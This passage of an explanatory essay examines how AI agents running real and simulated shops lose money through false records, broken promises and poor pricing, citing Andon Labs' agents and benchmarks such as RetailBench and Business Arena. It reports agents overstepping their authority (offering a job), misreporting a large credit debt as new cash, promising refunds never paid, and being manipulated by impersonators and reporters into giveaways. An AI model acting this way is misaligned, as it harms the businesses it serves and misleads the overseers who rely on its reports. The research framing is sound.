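Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, later told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and the agents in phase two still needed a lot of human help.

### Mistakes by honest people

An agent can record a false fact even when everyone involved means well. During phase two, an employee told Claudius that several people had been taking things from the fridge without paying. The agent asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves, although nobody had identified them. It then offered the employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Unlike either of these steps, counting the items in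 the fridge would have shown whether the stock list was wrong, whether or not the employee was right about the thefts.

At Andon Market, even an ordinary sale starts with the customer picking up a telephone and telling Luna what they are buying. Luna then creates the sale on an iPad. An NBC reporter had trouble buying a candle because Luna asked which one it was and it had no label. In September, an SFGate reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

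The reporter corrected Luna at once. If Luna had misheard the name as another soda at the same price, the sale would probably have gone through. The cash would have matched the bank, but the stock list would have shown one can too many of one soda and one too few of the other. A barcode scanner would prevent this if the goods have barcodes.

Luna also depends on its human staff to check the shelves. Slashdot quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report in which a clerk sometimes ignores requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. That is reasonable, but the agent has to record the request as unanswered, or it may treat his silence as confirmation.

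Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona. The café took in about 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Andon Labs recalls that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode. Mona's egg count may have been accurate, but the agent also needed facts about the kitchen, which it learned from the staff after placing the order.

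Other large orders are harder to explain. Business Today (2026) reports that the café received 3,000 nitrile gloves, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports over-ordering at Andon Market. The cause in either case could be a wrong stock figure or a poor guess about demand.

By November, Mona had stopped buying pastries and other fresh food because too much had gone to waste in the summer, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). At lunchtime, groups of customers asked for food and left without buying anything. A telephone on the wall for giving Mona feedback only repeated the opening hours. Cutting all fresh food may have been a bad decision in any case, but unless the baristas passed those requests on, Mona could not tell how many sales the café was losing, because sales figures would not include them.

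Neither business was profitable at last report, but the losses don't show how much these errors cost. After five months, Luna had taken in about $20,000 and had about $60,000 left of its $100,000 budget, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). It had therefore spent about $60,000. Rent would account for $37,500 of that if it came out of the same budget, at the $7,500 a month given in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

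### Customers who lie

Employees at AI companies enjoy trying to fool vending machines, and Andon Labs reports that each of its machines faced several attempts on most days. The machines are therefore useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often ordinary customers lie.

Some of these customers lied about who they were. The agents could see only a Slack user's display name, so someone created a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a human still had to approve every purchase. The agent should also have received each user's account number, which a customer cannot copy.

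In phase two of Project Vend, the agent Claudius held a vote to name its new manager. One employee claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir, and Claudius accepted the claim. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. If a shop's manager approves refunds, this kind of error could give a customer control over the money.

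Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the system. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, the newsroom's agent started with $1,000 and could place individual orders of up to $80. Slashdot notes that the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock and it went bankrupt. A limit on the size of each order does not restrict what the agent can give away.

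When a customer claims to have paid, the agent has to check the account itself, and the same check works whether the customer is lying or mistaken. A screenshot isn't enough, because a dishonest customer can forge one and a mistaken customer will probably send a real one of a payment that is still pending.

### Promises that no table holds

Most stock databases list each product on the shelf but often have no place to record a special price, goods the shop has yet to buy, or a refund it still owes.

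Suppose the can shop has 40 cans, which normally sell for $2 each. On Monday, the agent promises to sell a customer 20 cans on Friday at $1.50 each. It also takes $30 from another customer for a pre-order of 12 bottles of juice, which the shop has never stocked.

| | What the database shows | What the shop has agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cans | 40 at $2 | 20 promised at $1.50, 20 free to sell at $2 |
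| Juice | No entry | 12 bottles owed |
| Cash | $30 more than before | $30 more, but the shop owes the juice or a refund |

Even though everything in the database is correct, an agent that forgets Monday's conversations may sell 30 of the cans before Friday, charge the first customer $40 instead of $30, or spend the second customer's money on something else.

Claudius made promises like these in phase one, when it announced a pre-order service called "Custom Concierge" without an order database. It also let many customers use discount codes to lower prices it had already quoted. A promised refund is just as easy to lose track of, because the cash balance stays the same until the shop pays it. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes an agent in Andon Labs' vending simulation that told customers it would issue refunds and never did.

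Store credit can create much larger debts. One of Andon Labs' agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1 and offered $50 of future credit for $1. A customer whom the report calls Ben proposed buying 1,000 credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 worth of credit. Ben told it to "do the math correctly", and it agreed that he should get $50,000 worth. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit:

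| Event | Cash from Ben | Credit the shop owes him |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues the credit | $0 | $50,000 |
| Ben pays for it with $1,000 of the credit | $0 | $49,000 |
| Ben spends another $13 | $0 | $48,987 |

The agent calculated the final balance correctly but mistakenly treated the deal as new capital, when the shop had taken on a debt of almost $49,000. Later, when the agent asked Andon Labs for help, it reported an account balance of about $1,001 and described Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. Unless Ben had also sent real money, that cash existed only in the conversation. The agent had also promised another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, and it estimated the cost of its Happy Hour sales at $493,345, against revenue of $40. It eventually cancelled the orders.

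A promise can put money at risk even if the shop never handles any goods. In phase two, an employee asked to lock in a January price for onions. The manager agent proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 each, or $260. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the price rose or receive it if the price fell. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. The agent had based the $0.65 on one supplier's price range and planned to get exact quotes afterwards. It dropped the plan when another employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

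### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct way to prevent an invented payment account is to have software supply the account details instead of the model. The model calls a tool, and the software inserts the right link or account number from a fixed setting. Phase two's payment links could work this way. Someone has to update the setting if the shop changes accounts, and the shop can't take payments while the tool is broken. The model might also still type an invented account into an ordinary message. Software can scan for this, but it may then block legitimate messages, such as one confirming a supplier's bank details.

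Software should also be the only thing that can mark an order as paid. It can do this when it finds a payment in the account with the right amount and order number. Some customers will forget the number or pay from a partner's account, so a person has to sort out the exceptions. Collecting payment in advance protects the shop from customers who never pay, but the shop has to refund customers if it can't get their goods.

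Checking takes time, and with cheap goods the shop may prefer to trust the customer. Suppose it would otherwise lose the sale. If it makes profit m on a true claim and loses cost c on a false one, trusting customers pays as long as the share of false claims is below

m / (m + c)

The limit is 50% for cans that cost the shop $10 and sell for $20, but only 9% for a watch that cost it $300 and sells for $330. The formula assumes that customers don't change their behaviour, but more of them may lie once they learn that the shop doesn't check.

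The software should save a promise and send the message confirming it in one operation. The agent calls a tool with the customer, product, quantity, price and due date. The tool checks that the agent has the authority to make the promise, reserves any stock, saves the entry and writes the confirmation from it. This makes informal bargaining slower and more rigid. An agent could still make a promise in free text, so a second model may have to check its messages for unrecorded commitments. Andon Labs already uses models to look for misbehaviour, but to save money it gives them only a short stretch of messages, and they often can't tell whether the agent's statements are true.

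A log is also useless if the agent doesn't read it. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff, then lost track of it for months while one employee kept arriving late. Luna found the policy again only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory. An agent could forget a promised discount in the same way, so the software should apply the discount at checkout and remind the agent of each delivery before it is due.

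Human approval is still a sensible last check on large purchases, as the $5 MacBooks showed, but people aren't always available. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and when its staff took more than half an hour to respond, one manager agent declared a "nuclear payment" crisis and filled its records with useless notes and tasks about it. The approval tool should give each request a status, such as "waiting for a person since 6:30 p.m.", so the agent can tell the customer about the delay and move on to other work.

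## How a wrong record defeats a well-understood goal

A shop can follow a sensible rule and still lose nearly all its sales of a product because one number is wrong. Suppose customers want 10 cans a day, and the agent orders 40 more whenever the stock record is below 25 in the morning. Deliveries arrive the next morning. The record shows 40 cans, but 30 have gone missing and the shelf holds only 10.

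| Morning of | Record | Shelf | Sales that day | Order placed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Day 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Day 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Day 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | No |

The record goes down only when the shop sells a can, and the shop can't sell any from an empty shelf. The record therefore stays at 30, and the agent never orders again. In 30 days the shop sells 10 cans instead of 300. With a correct record and the same rule, the agent would have ordered on the first morning, and the shop would never have run out.

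A slightly smaller error does much less damage. Suppose only 20 cans are missing, so the record shows 30 and the shelf holds 10. The record drops to 20 on day 2 and the agent orders. It orders a day late each time, so the shop loses 60 of its 300 sales. In general, let E be the number of cans that exist only in the record and R the level below which the agent orders. Once the shelf is empty, the record equals E. If E is less than R, the agent may order late, but if E is R or more, it never orders.

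### Stock records in human shops

*Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2004) simulated a similar shop for a year. Customers wanted 10 units a day on average, and deliveries took three days. The shop ordered 50 units whenever its combined stock on hand and on order fell to 41 or less. Without theft or other losses, it missed 0.5% of its potential sales. When it lost one unit every ten days without noticing, or roughly 36 over the year, it missed 17%, or about 620 sales.

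The 41 units consisted of 30 to cover demand during the delivery time and a reserve of 11. Losses of 0.1 units a day take 110 days to use up that reserve, and until then customers can buy as usual. After that, the shop kept running out because it ordered too late. At slightly higher loss rates, it stopped ordering altogether before the end of the year.

Faster deliveries made the shop more vulnerable because it needed less stock to cover the delivery time. It therefore used a lower reorder point, and fewer missing units were enough to stop it from ordering. With instant deliveries and the same loss rate, ordering stopped after 95 days on average, and the shop missed three quarters of its potential sales.

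Wrong stock records are common in shops run by people. DeHoratius and Raman (*Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, 2008) report that 65% of nearly 370,000 records across 37 stores of one retailer were wrong. Kang and Gershwin describe a retailer where, on average, 51% of a store's records were exactly right and 76% were within five units. An error of one unit rarely matters, but Gel (2010) cites earlier research in which errors averaged 35% of the target stock level.

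Theft is only one cause of wrong stock records. A cashier may scan one of two similar products twice because they cost the same, or a customer may leave an item in the wrong aisle. Errors can build up quickly. Kang and Gershwin describe a test in which dozens of shops began with correct records for a best-selling product. Eight weeks later, the shops had fewer units than their records showed, and the difference averaged 5% of sales. These figures are about 20 years old, and shops with better tracking technology may do better now.

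AutoVend's database is always correct, so an agent can make this mistake only by relying on its own outdated figure. Results from such simulations may therefore understate how much wrong records would hurt an agent in a real shop.

### What a false belief costs

Let U(a, s) be the profit from action a when the true state is s. If a_b is the best action given the agent's belief and a_s is the best action given the true state, then

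cost of the false belief = U(a_s, s) − U(a_b, s)

If the can shop makes $1 profit per can, its false belief costs $290 in 30 days. An error costs nothing if it doesn't change the agent's decision. For example, an agent that believes it has 100 cans when it has 90 would not order more with either number.

The formula assumes that the agent chooses the best action for the state it believes it is in. If its judgement is poor, a wrong record can help. An agent that overspends on stock will lose less money if it believes it has less cash than it does, and correcting the recorded balance could increase its losses.

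### Errors that hide the evidence against them

Some false beliefs lead to actions that reveal the mistake, while others prevent the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct them.

| False belief | What the agent does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| There is $540 in the bank (really $480) | Tries to pay a $500 bill | The payment fails |
| A delivery has arrived | Sends someone to fetch the goods | The storeroom is empty |
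| There are 30 cans on the shelf (really none) | Orders nothing | Nothing sells, and the record stays at 30 |
| A supplier has closed (it is still open) | Buys elsewhere | The agent never finds out that the supplier could have delivered |
| Customers don't want juice (it had sold out) | Stops selling juice | Nobody can buy any |

A failed payment or an empty storeroom contradicts an agent's mistaken belief about its cash or stock, though agents in Vending-Bench often explained such evidence away. If a mistaken belief leads the agent to avoid a supplier or drop a product, it gets no evidence against that belief. This was partly true of Claude Opus 4.8's theory in MerchantBench that fewer listings would sell better, because the agent could no longer see what the products it had removed would have sold.

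Bayes' rule makes the difference precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the belief is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

If the agent would see the same thing whether its belief was true or false, the fraction is 1 and the agent learns nothing, no matter how long it waits.

In the can shop, the evidence exists, but the reorder rule doesn't use it. If daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, the chance that nobody wants a can on a given day is about 1 in 22,000, so a day without sales should make the agent check the shelf. A product that sells once every two days on average has no sales on 61% of days even when it is in stock, so the agent would have to wait about ten days before the lack of sales became suspicious.

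The agent might also wrongly conclude that customers no longer want the product. This can happen in AutoVend too, because Shi and colleagues show the agent only what each machine sold, not how many customers wanted something that had run out. If demand is 10 a day but the machine is empty half the time, average sales are only 5 a day, and an agent that orders for 5 a day will keep running out. A machine that is a quarter full is also half as attractive to customers as a full one, all else being equal, so sending less stock can cause the low sales that seem to justify it.

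A shop can protect itself by counting its stock even when nothing seems wrong. Kang and Gershwin found that two counts a year greatly reduced stockouts. *Exact Characterization of the Jointly Optimal Restocking and Auditing Policy* (Chehrazi, 2025) treats counting as a decision with a cost, like ordering. In that model, the shop sees demand only when it makes a sale and doesn't see its stock losses, so it has to decide when to restock and when to count.

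Kang and Gershwin also tested cheaper remedies in their simulated shop:

- **Resetting the record to zero after a day without sales.** This gets ordering started again, but it would lead to overstocking if the product simply sells slowly.
- **Subtracting the expected loss every day.** The record then keeps falling even when nothing sells, so ordering can't stop for good. When losses were 3% of demand and the shop knew this, it missed only 2.2% of its potential sales. But if the shop overestimated its losses by two percentage points, its average stock more than doubled.
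- **Holding more stock.** To get missed sales back to 0.5%, the shop had to raise its reorder point from 41 to 73 when it lost 1% of demand, and to 145 when it lost 3%.

### Losses with correct figures

The opposing view is that agents lose more money through poor pricing, product choice and bargaining than through wrong records. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. Its agent runs a simulated supermarket for 180 days, starting with 30,000 in cash and paying 600 a day in rent. It can choose from 96 products, each with five suppliers, and has shelf space for 40.

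For each order or price change, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the agent had first looked up the relevant information that day. For an order, this meant stock, recent sales, supplier prices and a sign of quality, such as return rates. GPT-5.5 had looked up everything required for 97% of its actions, but it finished with a net worth of 24,351, less than it started with. A rule-based program that the researchers call the oracle finished with 131,510.

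| | GPT-5.5 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Final net worth | 24,351 | 131,510 |
| Average distance from the estimated best price | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| Share of sold units returned | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Days with at least one product short of stock | 137 | 122 |
| Stockouts, returns and expiries with no follow-up within a week | 0.42% | 0.40% |

GPT-5.5 noticed problems about as reliably as the oracle, but it set worse prices and got more returns. Across all the language-model runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6% of order lines and the best-quality one for 21.5%. They also neglected most of their product range. In each model's best run, the agent ordered or repriced fewer than eight products a day, compared with 38 for the oracle.

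However, the oracle could see suppliers' true quality and the effect of each news story, which the agents had to work out, and this may explain part of the difference. Looking up a figure also doesn't guarantee that the agent understood it or still remembered it when it acted. Missing information did matter for some models. Grok-4.3 never looked up everything it needed before an action, and its store survived only 58 days. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis identifies weaknesses but doesn't prove what caused the losses.

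Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Business Arena*. They gave 15 models $80,000 each to run a wholesale export shop for 30 simulated days, with ten runs per model. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51% of runs lost money. The researchers' best program reached $436,195 using only information the agents could also get, which suggests that the agents could have done much better with the data available to them. But the researchers designed both the market and the program, so they knew what kinds of strategy were likely to work.

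Models that refreshed changing information more often tended to earn more. The rank correlation between published refresh rates and average net worth is about 0.7. Profit margin per order and use of capital each have a correlation of about 0.9 with net worth, but they are much closer to profit itself, so the higher figures don't show that they matter more. One exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which earned the most with a refresh rate of only 10%, while second-placed GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 87%.

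### Tracing losses to their causes

Business Arena can trace each gain or loss to the action that produced it. In one case, tariffs changed while the shop was selling to the United States. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new tariff, adjusted its prices and made $2,136.48 on the resulting order. MiniMax M2.5 resumed sales without looking up the change and lost $34.15. Its information was out of date and its minimum price left out tariffs and shipping, so a current tariff figure would not have helped unless the agent had also changed its pricing formula.

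DeepSeek V4 Pro lost far more money despite having the information it needed. The simulator warned it that it was trading without a permit, and it wrote that it had to fix this, but it never applied for one. It committed 34 violations in that run and paid $80,000 in fines, as much as its starting capital. GLM-5.2 similarly recognised that its advertising was losing money but kept restarting it.

Pan and colleagues present such cases individually and don't add up how much money agents lost to each cause. Tracing a loss to an action doesn't explain why the agent took it. A price below cost could come from an outdated cost figure, an arithmetic error or a deliberate attempt to gain customers. To calculate how much of the loss each cause accounts for, someone would have to compare the true figures with what the agent had seen and written before each costly decision.

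Pan and colleagues also ran scripted shops that differed in one part of their strategy. The table compares the better and worse versions:

| What the worse version did | Its final net worth | Better version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced close to purchase cost | $35,697 | $144,069 | $108,372 |
| Bought in bulk without considering demand | $65,816 | $144,069 | $78,253 |
| Reacted to misleading signs of incidents | $74,264 | $106,693 | $32,429 |
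| Ignored tariffs when choosing markets | $70,267 | $99,899 | $29,632 |
| Ignored market events | $91,883 | $115,791 | $23,908 |

Poor pricing did the most damage in these tests, and the shop could have avoided it without any new information. But the amount of damage depends on how extreme the researchers made each bad strategy. Pricing every product close to cost is a severe mistake, and a milder one would have done less damage. None of the tests gave a shop a false cash balance or stock count, so we can't use them to compare pricing errors with errors in the shop's own records.

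### Changing the record and nothing else

To measure the effect of wrong records directly, researchers have to keep the goal the same and change only the agent's information. Kang and Gershwin could do this because their shop followed a fixed rule. A language model is harder to test because any added text may also change how it reasons, as the wrong totals did in Sinha and colleagues' bookkeeping test.

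Business Arena has a feature that would help. It can save a run, including the market, the agent's files and everything in its context window, and then start several copies from the same moment. Researchers could save a run on day 10 and continue it in five ways:

1. They change nothing.
2. They give the agent a verified statement of its cash, stock, orders and promises on every turn.
3. They add an equally long text that contains no new information about the business, to test whether extra text alone affects the agent.
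4. They change one figure in the agent's notes or in a tool's reply.
5. They leave the agent's information alone but have a tested program set its prices and order quantities.

The fourth version should include errors that the agent's next action would reveal, such as an overstated bank balance, and errors that would hide the evidence, such as cans that exist only in the record. Researchers could then measure how often the agent detects the false figure, how often it returns to normal trading, and how long each takes. They would also need to count false alarms in the unchanged runs, because an agent that doubts every figure would detect every error but spend its time checking.

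The copies would have to run for some time after the change. In one test with Qwen 3.8 Max Preview, Pan and colleagues repeatedly made several copies of a run and continued only the most promising. The final net worth was $108,878 when they chose every five days and $93,111 when they chose every day. This was a single case, but it suggests that the shop that looks best after one day may not be the best investment.

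The experiment would also need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two versions at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 16σ²/d² runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For Claude Fable 5, σ was $34,141 in Business Arena, so researchers would need about 21 runs per version to detect a $30,000 difference and nearly 190 to detect a $10,000 difference. Starting the copies from the same saved moment should reduce these numbers, because they would share everything that happened before it.

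Even then, there may be no single answer to how much of the loss comes from wrong records. Suppose researchers also combine verified records with the program's decisions and get these profits:

| | Agent's own decisions | Program's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own records | $100 | $115 |
| Verified records | $110 | $150 |

Correcting the records adds $10 if the agent keeps making its own decisions, but $35 if the program makes them. Better records would therefore account for 20% to 70% of the $50 improvement, depending on which change came first.
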